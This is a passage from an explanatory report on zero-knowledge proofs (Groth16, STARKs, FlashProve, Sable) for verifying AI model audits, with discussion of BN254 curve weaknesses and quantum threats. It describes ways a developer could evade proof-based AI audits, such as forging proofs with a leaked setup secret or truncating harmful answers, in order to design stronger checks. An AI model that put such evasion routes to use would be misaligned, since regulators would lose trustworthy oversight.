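Suppose gas costs a billionth of an ether per unit and an ether costs $2,000. Checking the Groth16 proof then costs 45 cents, and checking the STARK costs $24. At 1,000 proofs a day, the daily cost is about $450 for Groth16 and $24,000 for the STARK.

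The gap is likely to widen with Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam. The Ethereum Improvement Proposals planned for the upgrade include a new minimum of 64 gas per byte of data but leave the prices of pairings and other computation unchanged. The STARK would then cost 19.2 million gas, 85 times as much as the Groth16 check. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that the upgrade also changes the price of storing data, but a verifier contract needs hardly any storage. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the upgrade reaches the Hoodi test network on 15 December 2026, so the old prices still apply on the main network.

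Ethereum also sells cheaper data space in "blobs", but a contract can't read a blob's contents directly, only a commitment to them. Covering many claims with one proof also cuts the cost per claim. If one STARK covers 1,000 claims, each claim's share is 12,000 gas, far less than a separate Groth16 check.

Researchers are also trying to make hash-based proofs short enough for contracts. PSE's *Client-Side Proving (CSP)*, a research roadmap, sets a target of less than 1.5 million gas for checking a quantum-resistant proof on Ethereum. That would limit the proof to about 37 KB at 40 gas per byte, or about 23 KB at 64 gas per byte. No quantum-resistant system in *Benchmarks Report* with both zero knowledge and 128-bit security has proofs nearly that small.

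### What a regulator's office pays

A regulator that receives 1,000 proofs a day and checks them on its own computer pays only for storage, bandwidth and processor time. The table uses the verification times that Sheybani and colleagues measured for Arkworks and RISC Zero.

| | Groth16, 128 bytes | STARK, 300 KB |
|---|---|---|
| Data per day | 128 KB | 300 MB |
| Data in ten years | 467 MB | 1.1 TB |
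| Checking time per day | 1.3 seconds | 45 seconds |

The STARKs are over 2,000 times larger, but ten years of them fit on one ordinary hard drive. A day's worth takes 24 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. Even with software as slow as snarkjs, the regulator could check all 1,000 proofs in about 11 minutes. Having one person review how the developers chose their grading programs would cost far more.

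Proof size can still matter outside a blockchain when the proof isn't sent over a network. A Groth16 proof fits in one QR code on a printed certificate, whereas a 300 KB proof would need about a hundred QR codes.

Groth16 requires more storage from the developer than a STARK does, because the prover has to download a large key before proving anything. *Benchmarks Report* found that the files for a SHA-256 circuit took up 592 MB, while Cairo-M, a STARK-based virtual machine, needed 492 bytes. If the 592 MB were for the longest message in the test, that is roughly 600 bytes per equation. Carolino and colleagues estimate that proofs for AI accountability, such as where a model's data came from, need more than 2<sup>23</sup> equations. At the same ratio, the key would be at least 5 GB. The regulator needs these files only if it wants to check the ceremony for itself.

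### Wrapping a STARK in a Groth16 proof

A wrapped proof combines a STARK's flexible, setup-free proving with Groth16's small proof size. The prover generates a STARK, then uses Groth16 to prove that it has one the STARK verifier would accept. RISC Zero's virtual machine works this way. L2BEAT's *zk catalog*, which tracks the proof systems that blockchain projects use, lists the virtual machine's final step as a Groth16 proof on BN254, made with snarkjs.

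Suppose the regulator has published a program that runs a model, grades its answers and checks the count against the limit. (RISC Zero needed 57 seconds for one small matrix multiplication, so a developer wouldn't run a large language model this way, but a more specialised STARK could go through the same final steps.) The developer then does the following:

1. It runs the program on the virtual machine, which records every instruction. The software cuts the record into segments and makes a STARK for each.
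2. It merges the STARKs in pairs. For each pair, it makes a new STARK that proves that both were valid, and it repeats this until only one is left. This proof is about 218 KB long, whatever the length of the original program.
3. It makes one more STARK of the same claim with a different hash function, one that suits the field in which the Groth16 circuit works.
4. It runs the STARK verifier as a Groth16 circuit. The whole STARK is the witness, and the public values include a hash that identifies the program and its output.
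5. It sends the regulator the three points of the Groth16 proof, along with the program's output.

Step 3 makes step 4 practical. The unoptimised STARK from the earlier calculation requires the verifier to recompute about 19,000 hashes. Sheybani and colleagues needed 59,281 equations for one SHA-256 hash, so at that rate the Groth16 circuit would have more than a billion. A hash function designed for such circuits takes a few hundred equations per hash, which reduces the total to about five million.

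The regulator checks the three points with the Groth16 verification key, then confirms that the public values match the output and the program it published. Without the second check, a developer could send a valid proof about a program that always reports a pass, because the same key verifies proofs about any program.

Because the Groth16 circuit only checks STARKs, it stays the same when the regulator changes its grading program. One ceremony can therefore serve every program, which removes the main practical drawback of Groth16 for AI audits. RISC Zero's keys come from the 238-contribution ceremony described earlier. RISC Zero would need to repeat the ceremony's second phase only if it changed the STARK verifier inside the circuit, for example to fix a mistake.

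Other projects wrap their STARKs in a PLONK-style proof, which uses a universal setup. L2BEAT lists OpenVM as one example. It also describes Boojum, the prover of the blockchain project ZKsync. Boojum combines STARKs recursively, targets 100 bits of security and finishes with PLONK or a variant called Fflonk.

Wrapping a proof takes extra computing time. Hulek and colleagues found that wrapping a virtual machine's proof produced one the size of a Groth16 proof, but "at a high proving cost".

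### What the wrapper brings back

Anyone who can forge the outer proof doesn't need an inner STARK. Someone with RISC Zero's δ, for example, can forge a proof about any program and any output. A wrapped proof is therefore only as secure as the weaker of its two layers, and its verifier relies on the ceremony and the strength of BN254 as well as everything the inner STARK depends on.

Wrapping also removes the STARK's resistance to quantum computers. Ethereum IPTF warns that the wrapper "reintroduces pairing assumptions and the matching PQ [post-quantum] exposure". A project that advertises its proofs as "STARK-based" may still require users to trust a setup ceremony, so a regulator should find out which proof its software checks.

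The wrapper helps protect the developer's secrets because Groth16 reveals nothing about its witness, which here is the STARK. Even if the inner proof doesn't mask the weights properly, someone who sees only the outer proof can't use that flaw to learn about them.

### Asking for the inner STARK

A regulator that checks proofs on its own computer can ask for the STARK from step 2 without the wrapper. The developer has to make that STARK anyway, so this saves the developer the work of wrapping it. At RISC Zero's proof size of 218 KB, 1,000 proofs a day take up 218 MB. The regulator then doesn't depend on the ceremony or on BN254, and the proof should remain convincing even if someone later builds a large quantum computer. But the developer has to make sure the STARK masks the witness, since there is no Groth16 layer to hide it.

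Ethereum plans to do much the same for its own blocks. According to ethpanda's *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗*, those proofs must not depend on a trusted setup. The 300 KiB limit is acceptable because validators will check the proofs with their own software, not inside a contract.

Some claims need both kinds of proof. For example, a contract might release a payment once a model passes its audit, while a regulator keeps the evidence for ten years. The developer can send the wrapped proof to the contract and the inner STARK to the regulator. This also makes a leaked setup secret harder to exploit, because a forger who used it to get a false proof past the contract would have no valid STARK to give the regulator. A regulator that doesn't want to store every STARK can require developers to keep them and request a random sample.

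## The security of the elliptic curves under Groth16

The reference string still encodes the setup secret τ after the participants delete it, because the string contains the points *G* and τ*G*. Anyone who could compute τ from those two points, a calculation called a discrete logarithm, would recover the secret. In the small ceremony with Alice, Bob and Carol, the attacker would get 30 from 30*G* without learning anyone's share. This attack is no harder against a ceremony with 100,000 honest participants than against a ceremony with one.

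An attacker who computes one discrete logarithm to recover τ from a phase-one file can forge proofs for every circuit built on that file, even if each project ran its own second phase perfectly. Repeating the ceremony on the same curve would produce a new τ, but the attacker could recover it in the same way. Groth16's soundness therefore depends on how hard discrete logarithms are to compute on the chosen curve. For BN254, which most deployments use, estimates of that difficulty have fallen considerably.

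### Why pairings make a curve easier to attack

An attacker can try to compute τ from points on the curve. The best general method takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, or about 2<sup>127</sup> for BN254. Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006 that having the point for a suitable power τ<sup>*d*</sup> reduces the work by a factor of about √*d*. Perpetual Powers of Tau publishes enough powers to reduce it to about 2<sup>113</sup> steps, which is still far too many to carry out.

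Pairings give the attacker a second way to find τ. Because *e*(τ*G*, *H*) = *e*(*G*, *H*)<sup>τ</sup>, the attacker can pair *G* and τ*G* with *H* and search for τ in the target group. Its elements belong to a finite field, where the attacker can use factorisation. No similar method is known for points on a well-chosen curve.

A small example shows why factorisation helps. Suppose the attacker is working in the field with 101 elements and wants the exponent *s* for which 2<sup>*s*</sup> = 55. Exponents that differ by a multiple of 100 give the same result, because 2<sup>100</sup> = 1.

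1. The attacker notices that 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 = 27 = 3³. So if 3 = 2<sup>*k*</sup>, then 3*k* must equal 7, which gives *k* = 69 (3 · 69 = 207).
2. Doubling 55 gives 110 = 9 = 3². So *s* + 1 = 2 · 69 = 138, which wraps round to 38, and *s* = 37.

The attacker never had to try the exponents one by one, and the first step doesn't depend on the target. To find the exponent *s* that gives 91, the attacker doubles 91 to get 182 ≡ 81 = 3⁴ (mod 101). Then *s* + 1 ≡ 4 · 69 = 276 ≡ 76 (mod 100), so *s* = 75.

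The number field sieve is a much more elaborate version of this method, and it also does most of its computation before it needs a target. Somebody who completed that part for BN254's target field could then find other secrets on the same curve with a small fraction of the original computation. These would include the τ of a project that started from a different contribution to Perpetual Powers of Tau, and the τ of any later ceremony.

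ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame*, a list of curves for people to try to break, illustrates the difference between the two routes. It rates a 52-bit pairing-friendly curve at 2<sup>26</sup> steps, the square root of 2<sup>52</sup>, as the direct attack would suggest. The direct attack would take 2<sup>64</sup> steps on a 128-bit curve, but the list gives about 2<sup>34</sup> for its pairing-friendly curve of that size because the sieve is faster.

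BN254 is better protected than those practice curves because its pairing maps into a much larger field. The curve's coordinates come from a field with *p* elements, where *p* is a 254-bit prime, and the target field has *p*<sup>12</sup> elements, a 3,048-bit number. An enormous target field would make pairings too slow. secp256k1, the curve that secures Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, doesn't need fast pairings. Its target field is so large that no computer could store a single element, so the second route is useless against it.

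### From 128 bits to 100

When developers adopted BN254, they expected a target field of about 3,000 bits to give 128 bits of security. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster sieve that exploits two features of curves like BN254. First, the target field's extension degree, 12, isn't prime, so the field can be built up in stages. Second, *p* is the value of a short polynomial, 36*x*⁴ + 36*x*³ + 24*x*² + 6*x* + 1, at a particular integer *x*. Both features let the attacker work with smaller numbers, which are more likely to factor into small primes.

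Sakemi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Pairing-Friendly Curves*, a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, concluded that BN254 provides no more than 100 bits, although many software libraries had adopted it as a 128-bit curve. Work on the draft continued into 2026. In a mailing-list exchange that May, preserved in Aranha (2026), *Re: Pairing-Friendly Curves*, Yumi Sakemi gave estimates for two stronger curves:

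| Curve | Size of the prime | Size of the target field | Estimated security before December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | 254 bits | 3,048 bits | At most 100 bits |
| BLS12-381 | 381 bits | 4,572 bits | About 126 bits |
| BN462 | 462 bits | 5,544 bits | About 134 bits |

The draft's guideline for 128-bit security is a prime of at least 461 bits, which BLS12-381 doesn't meet. Sakemi wanted to keep BLS12-381 anyway because Ethereum and Zcash already use it. Diego Aranha, a cryptographer at Aarhus University, objected to BN462 because a slightly smaller curve, BN446, would be up to 20% faster with only about 3 bits less security.

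The estimate of 126 bits for BLS12-381 also leaves out the published powers of τ. Zcash's Sapling setup has about two million of them, and Cheon's method would use them to find τ in about 2<sup>117</sup> steps.

BN462 would be an awkward replacement for BN254 in Groth16. A fast prover needs to label its gates with a set of numbers whose size is a large power of two, and that power must divide one less than the number of points in the curve's group. The largest such power is only 4 for BN462, compared with 2<sup>28</sup> for BN254, which is also the limit on the size of circuits that Perpetual Powers of Tau supports.

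In December 2026 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, cited a much lower figure of 78 bits for BN254. It is unclear which analysis this comes from, so it deserves less weight than the 100-bit limit, which rests on published work that other researchers have checked. If the 78-bit figure is right, an attack is feasible. An attacker with 10,000 machines, each carrying out a trillion steps a second, would need about four million years at 100 bits but only about one year at 78 bits.

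### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its main new reason, according to the notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that a deadline under the agency's existing transition plan fell on 1 January, and that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

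The NSA and two other federal bodies issued a milder statement the same day, saying they saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the NSA's own notice, in which the agency called the discoveries a significant threat. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat.

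None of these officials named an algorithm. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA (an older encryption method) or elliptic curves. On 3 December, nine Bitcoin developers said they knew of no concrete attack, though they had no access to non-public information.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) after their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings before the statement. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not immediately threaten the public. They also said that the post-quantum standards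 of NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected.

The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They justified doing the research by arguing that defenders need time to act and that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that both companies will switch their own systems by mid-2027. They had previously expected to need several more years.

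Ethereum Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso issued the first public warning specifically about BN254 on 6 December. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes their central sentence: "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers." Drake said that well-resourced adversaries could already carry out attacks. The researchers advised users of Tornado Cash, whose pools held about $444 million, to withdraw their money calmly over the coming weeks. Tornado Cash's contracts can't be changed to use another curve. Users of ordinary Ethereum wallets didn't need to take any action.

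The same day, Buterin commented on BLS12-381, the curve Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks and the usual alternative to BN254 for Groth16. He downgraded it to "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe" (Halvorsen, *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe*, 2026). He said Ethereum had reworked its plans to rely more on hash functions. Ethereum has not settled on a replacement for the validators' signatures or set a date for the change (EconoTimes, *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures*, 2026).

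### How strong the evidence is

The published evidence indicates that BN254 has offered at most 100 bits of security since 2016, which was already a reason to avoid it for new systems. The evidence doesn't establish that anyone can break the curve today, and CoinLab found no description of an attack in the coverage of the Ethereum Foundation's warning.

The two AI companies confirm that they have found something serious, but what they have made public doesn't show whether it affects pairing-friendly curves. The phrase "cryptography that protects the internet" could refer to RSA, to discrete logarithms in finite fields, or to elliptic curves. These possibilities would have different consequences:

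- A better way to find discrete logarithms in finite fields could hurt BN254 and BLS12-381 through their pairings. It would leave secp256k1 alone.
- A better attack on elliptic curves in general could affect all three.
- A better way to factor large numbers would directly affect only RSA. But factoring and discrete logarithms in finite fields both use the number field sieve, and an improvement to one has often helped with the other.

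BN254 is exposed in every case, and it started with the smallest security margin. Withdrawing money from a pool also costs little compared with losing it, so the Ethereum Foundation had good reason to warn people about BN254 first, even if its researchers knew no more than the public.

All more specific claims are rumours. On 5 December, Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that they had become precise enough to ask how strong 256-bit elliptic curves would be if the rumours were true. Buterin said his view of BLS12-381 drew on unverified "whisper networks". On 8 December, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. EconoTimes acknowledges that the scope of the weakness is unverified,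 and the joint statement does not give these dates or mention elliptic curves.

For a regulator of AI, it also matters who has the withheld findings. A company developing advanced models may be the first to learn how to break the curve that its own safety proofs rely on. There is no evidence that either company would use such knowledge to forge a proof. But the proof is supposed to let the regulator check a claim without trusting the developer, and it can't do that if the developer may know a way to compute τ.

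### One quantum computation, many forgeries

A large enough quantum computer would break both curves, regardless of what the AI companies have found. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let it find discrete logarithms efficiently. *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper* (Ivezic, 2026) collects recent estimates of the logical qubits and Toffoli gates needed to break secp256k1. Logical qubits are units of quantum memory protected against errors, and Toffoli gates are among the most resource-intensive operations.

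| Estimate for secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 reference design | 2,330 | About 130 billion |
| 2026, full algorithm with fewer gates | About 1,460 | 56 million |

The company QuEra demonstrated about 96 logical qubits in January 2026, the most anyone has shown publicly. The machine in the second row would need about 15 times as many and would have to keep them stable throughout a long calculation.

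These figures are for secp256k1, but the attack on BN254 would be of similar size. One of the 2026 designs needs about 4.355 qubits for each bit of the prime, plus a smaller amount, which comes to at least 1,106 qubits for BN254 and 1,659 for BLS12-381. The attack would probably need more gates than it does on secp256k1, whose prime has a special form that simplifies the arithmetic. Moving from BN254 to BLS12-381 adds about 26 bits of security against the best published classical sieve, but a quantum attacker would need only about 50% more qubits.

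The computing resources needed for the attack may also fall without much warning. When Google's quantum team published its estimate in March 2026, it withheld the circuits and released only a zero-knowledge proof that they existed. André Schrottenloher reconstructed the main technique and published his own circuits 63 days later. The AI companies' findings could stay secret for longer, since outsiders don't know which algorithm to study, but a regulator shouldn't rely on that.

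Groth16 is an unusually attractive target for a quantum computer because its users rely on one shared secret, τ. A thief stealing from many Bitcoin wallets has to run the machine again for each wallet's key, but an attacker on Groth16 needs to run it only once to get τ, a number of about 77 digits. Anyone with τ can then forge proofs on an ordinary laptop for every circuit that uses the same string. The attacker could rent a quantum computer for that one calculation, then sell τ or lose it to another thief. The regulator might never learn that the calculation had taken place.

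The same is true of a classical attack. Even if a government had to spend a year and a billion dollars to find τ, it could then forge more proofs at almost no additional cost.

### The effect on hash functions

zk-STARKs contain no hidden number for a quantum computer to find. A quantum attacker would have to go after the hash function, where the known methods give a much smaller advantage. Grover's algorithm searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, so finding an input that matches a given 256-bit hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> quantum steps instead of 2<sup>256</sup> ordinary ones. Finding two inputs with the same hash takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps on an ordinary computer. In theory a quantum computer needs only about 2<sup>85</sup>, but that method requires an impractical amount of memory.

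Grover's algorithm also helps a cheating prover search for lucky challenges in a non-interactive proof. If an ordinary attacker would need 2<sup>128</sup> attempts to get a false proof accepted, a quantum attacker would need about 2<sup>64</sup>. But the steps of Grover's algorithm must run in sequence, so a single machine running a million steps a second would take more than 500,000 years, and 100 machines would be only 10 times faster. The attacker would also have to repeat the search for every new false claim, because a lucky challenge for one proof doesn't work for another. A designer who wants a larger security margin can add queries and use a longer hash, which makes the proof larger.

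The December statements are mildly reassuring about hash functions. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, relies entirely on standard hash functions. If the AI companies' findings don't affect SLH-DSA, they presumably don't break those functions. The statements don't offer the same reassurance about the newer, circuit-friendly hash functions that many STARK systems use, since none of NIST's post-quantum standards relies on them. They also don't settle how many queries a STARK needs, which is a separate mathematical question.

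A STARK intended to last should therefore use a well-studied hash with an output of at least 256 bits, even though this makes proving slower.

### Proofs that must stay credible for years

A Groth16 proof made today may be needed in court in 2036. By then, somebody may have computed τ and be able to produce a proof of the opposite claim that also passes verification, so the original proof would lose its value as evidence. It would still hide the developer's weights, so the NSA's worry about data that adversaries collect now and decrypt later doesn't apply to it.

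A reliable timestamp can preserve trust in a proof made before anyone could compute τ, just as it can when a setup secret leaks. The regulator could publish a hash of each proof in a newspaper on the day it arrives. A digital signature on the date wouldn't be enough if it relied on an elliptic curve, because an attacker might be able to forge the signature too.

It is hard to decide which dates are early enough. The AI companies have not disclosed when they made their discoveries, and someone else could have found a weakness first, since it has always existed. A proof from 2020 is probably safe from any attack that depended on the AI models of 2026, but a BN254 proof from late 2026 has much less protection, even with a perfect timestamp.

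For BN254 proofs that still matter, the regulator should ask the developer to prove the claim again with a hash-based system. If the original proof wrapped a STARK, that inner STARK may be enough.

BLS12-381 is harder to judge. By published estimates, breaking it is far beyond the reach of a company or a criminal group, and it could still serve for a claim that expires within a few months. But the three rival states that want to check one another's AI models have to consider an attack that is "maybe within nation-state reach". Each of them could contribute honestly to the ceremony, delete its share, and still not know whether one of the others had computed τ from the published points.

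## Proof systems chosen for AI and regulatory claims

Three systems for proving what a large language model wrote appeared in November 2026. All three work without a setup secret and, like zk-STARKs, build on Reed–Solomon codes and hash functions. Designers still choose Groth16 for some claims whose circuit rarely changes, such as claims about identity documents.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, the company behind Starknet. The choice of a hash-based system is unsurprising, since Anthropic lists Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi, who had helped design STIR and WHIR, among the contributors. The provider commits to a model's weights, and a proof then shows that this model produced a particular text. The verifier can be a customer, an outside evaluator or a regulator.

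In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes that the provider encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code and hashes the result into Merkle trees with BLAKE2b, a well-studied hash function. No setup ceremony is needed. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) groups the system with Starknet's proofs and reports that Anthropic describes it as secure against quantum computers.

The provider uses secret random numbers when it makes the commitment, but only to hide the weights. Someone who stole these numbers might learn something about the weights, but still couldn't prove a false claim. In Groth16, by contrast, a stolen setup secret allows false proofs but doesn't expose the witness.

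The commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches, because each batch of proofs reveals some entries of the encoded weights and the random numbers can disguise only so many of them. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Making a new commitment takes about 39 minutes. The regulator would also need evidence that the new commitment contains the weights it audited, because two hiding commitments to the same weights look unrelated.

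FlashProve is fastest when it proves many requests together. Razzaq lists 111 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for batches of 24 on one H100, a data-centre GPU, but only 17 for a single request. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one other system had proved this model before, taking 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. That is more than 5,000 times as long per token, though the hardware may have differed. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times ordinary use, or 94 times when compared with the ordinary software at its heaviest tested load.

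### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's Claude models helped build FlashProve. Constantin explains that Claude's design choices can be hard for people to audit, so the team wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean of the protocol's main security guarantees: completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge.

The team also wrote two verifiers. As Pogorelec explains, one is a slow Lean program, and the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is a faster C++ program for daily use, which gave the same result as the Lean program on every test proof. A regulator that doubts the C++ program could recheck a sample of proofs with the Lean program.

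The team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the other two. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make the regulator accept a false claim, because soundness holds against any prover. But it could leak the developer's weights, because zero knowledge depends on the prover masking the values it reveals. The developer therefore has more reason than the regulator to audit that program.

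### Running the regulator's test with FlashProve

Suppose the regulator uses FlashProve for its 10,000 prompts, and each prompt and its answer together fit within the 1,024-token limit. The developer generates the proofs in 417 batches, which takes one H100 about 26 hours. The 10,000 proofs take up 188 GB, at 18.78 MB each. Checking one proof takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so checking all of them takes about 58 hours, or about two and a half hours if a computer with enough memory runs 24 checks at once.

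This is feasible, but the regulator now receives 10,000 answers instead of one statement about their total. It can grade them itself, so the grading program doesn't have to be part of any circuit, and the regulator can update it every month without changing the proof system. The developer keeps less secret than in the original example, where the regulator learned only that at most 100 answers were harmful. A court that wanted to check the result would also need the prompts and the answers.

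The test would also depend on which tokens each proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but it also accepts some tokens that aren't the model's top choice. (The calculation above assumes that this policy runs at the same speed.) Where several words pass, a dishonest developer could pick a harmless one. FlashProve also accepts truncated replies, so a developer could end each harmful answer just before the harmful part, unless the regulator rejects answers that lack the model's end-of-text marker.

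A more basic problem is that FlashProve runs a whole-number version of the model. Solberg notes that on two sets of text, this version's top choice of token differed from the usual 16-bit version's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If such differences are independent, the chance that both versions agree on 100 tokens in a row is less than one in a thousand, even at the lower rate. Many of the differences probably change the wording more than the meaning. But unless the developer also serves the whole-number version to the public, the regulator will have tested something slightly different from what people use.

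Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

### Exact proofs and sampled proofs

Tomer Solberg's Sable, from MoonMath.ai, also proves a whole-number version of a model, but its proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule, and any random choices, which must follow from a seed fixed in the statement. A developer therefore couldn't steer or shorten an answer without the proof failing. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens.

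Sable's commitment is an ordinary Merkle root. Anyone who has the weights can recompute it, and it can be reused indefinitely. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and the regulator's test alone would use half that number. He therefore recommends Sable for models with public weights, and for auditors.

An auditor who is allowed to see the weights could rerun the model instead. Solberg's whole-number version makes this easier because it gives exactly the same answer on every machine. A Sable proof is more useful to someone without the hardware to run the model, such as a court checking one disputed answer years later on an ordinary computer.

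Song (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider should prove what it actually serves. The provider commits to the deployed model with its usual rounding, and the proof checks random samples of the computation, accepting results within a rounding tolerance. Song also points out that a whole-number version of the model can leak information through failed proofs. If the provider can't produce a proof whenever that version disagrees with the deployed model, each failure reveals something about the hidden computation.

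(Song uses the term "setup proof" for evidence about the weight commitment. It has nothing to do with a trusted setup.)

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| What the proof checks | One token, or all tokens loosely | Every token exactly | Random samples, within a tolerance |
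| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8.4 MB |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 223 seconds for 24 requests | 92.5 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Verification | 21 seconds | 19 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but the argument is unfinished |

The three tests used different GPUs, so their proving times are only roughly comparable. The smallest of these proofs is about 65,000 times the size of a 128-byte Groth16 proof. None of the designers needed to fit a proof into a blockchain transaction, and a verifier can download even Sable's proof in about 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

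Sampling makes verification take very little computation, but Song's default settings are unsuitable for a safety claim. A provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. These settings are enough to catch a provider that routes customers to a cheaper model, which is Song's aim, but changing a few words can turn a harmful answer into a harmless one. Lowering both limits from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take 6.6 times as much computation, and a developer could still replace almost a tenth of the tokens.

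Sable's published security figures are the most conservative of the three. Solberg calculates an error of at most one in 2<sup>103</sup> from proven results about proximity gaps, so the failure of the older conjecture doesn't affect it. He uses the general-purpose hash function BLAKE3 throughout. A newer, circuit-friendly hash would make it easier to compress the proofs later, but would add another assumption.

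### Why most machine-learning provers left Groth16

Groth16 was one of the first proof systems researchers used for machine learning. South and colleagues report that a 2021 system used it, and that later work became faster by switching to Halo2, a relative of PLONK.

Provers use precomputed tables for the steps of a neural network that aren't additions or multiplications. Efficient table checks usually need a random challenge chosen after the prover has committed to its values. Plain Groth16 has no stage for such a challenge, so the designer has to write each of these neural network steps as equations or modify the proof system.

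South and colleagues proved benchmark results with ezkl, a toolkit that turns common model files into Halo2 circuits. Each proof shows that a committed model got a certain score, and anyone can verify it. ezkl normally uses KZG commitments, so it needs a universal setup like PLONK's. A new architecture therefore doesn't require a new ceremony, but everyone who relies on the score still has to trust that nobody knows the setup secret τ.

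*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, a system that needs no trusted setup and whose proofs stay the same size regardless of the model's depth.

In its summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verification, FAR.AI reports that proofs of inference used to be many orders of magnitude slower than inference itself. It describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". If that happens, it will probably be because provers get faster, since a trusted setup has little effect on how much of the model the prover has to process.

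### Proving age from an identity document

Digital identity is closer to everyday use than AI auditing. A website may have to check that a visitor is over 18, but it doesn't need the visitor's name or date of birth. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the visitor holds a document with a valid government signature and an early enough birth date.

Google released its zero-knowledge proof libraries on 3 July 2025. Stapelberg (2025), in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, presents them as support for age checks in the EU and as part of a partnership with Sparkasse, the German savings banks. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat designed the proof system at Google. It is built around hash functions and Reed–Solomon codes and needs no trusted setup. A phone can make a proof of a few hundred kilobytes in roughly a second.

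Frigo and shelat wanted a system that governments could adopt without changing how they issue documents. Most official documents are signed with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme that is awkward to check inside a circuit, so Frigo and shelat put much of their work into making that check fast. They also wanted to avoid the new cryptographic assumptions that a pairing-based system would have required.

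Microsoft's Crescent proves similar claims about existing credentials, such as driving licences and employer-issued tokens, but uses Groth16. When the user installs a credential, the wallet makes one slow Groth16 proof for it. On each later visit to a website, the wallet re-randomises that proof in tens of milliseconds, using the property that lets anyone make a second Groth16 proof from a first. Two websites can't tell from the proofs that they had the same visitor.

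Each type of credential needs its own circuit and so its own setup. This is a modest burden, because governments seldom change the format of a driving licence. A leaked setup secret would be more serious, because whoever had it could forge a proof of any age for every website that uses the key, and no website could detect the forgery. A million websites can't all contribute to a setup ceremony, as three rival states can, so nearly all of them would have to trust strangers. With Google's libraries, a website needs only a correct copy of the verifier program.

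Google's choice doesn't make age checks safe from quantum computers, because the government signs the documents with ECDSA, which relies on an elliptic curve. Someone who broke the curve could forge the signature and then make a valid proof about a fake document, even if the proof system itself remained secure. An audit of an AI model can avoid this problem because the developer's commitment can be a hash, so nothing in the claim has to depend on a curve.

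Microsoft has also developed a system without that weakness. *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (Setty, 2026) announces a prover for programs in standard programming languages and describes its security as quantum-resistant, a property no Groth16 system can have.

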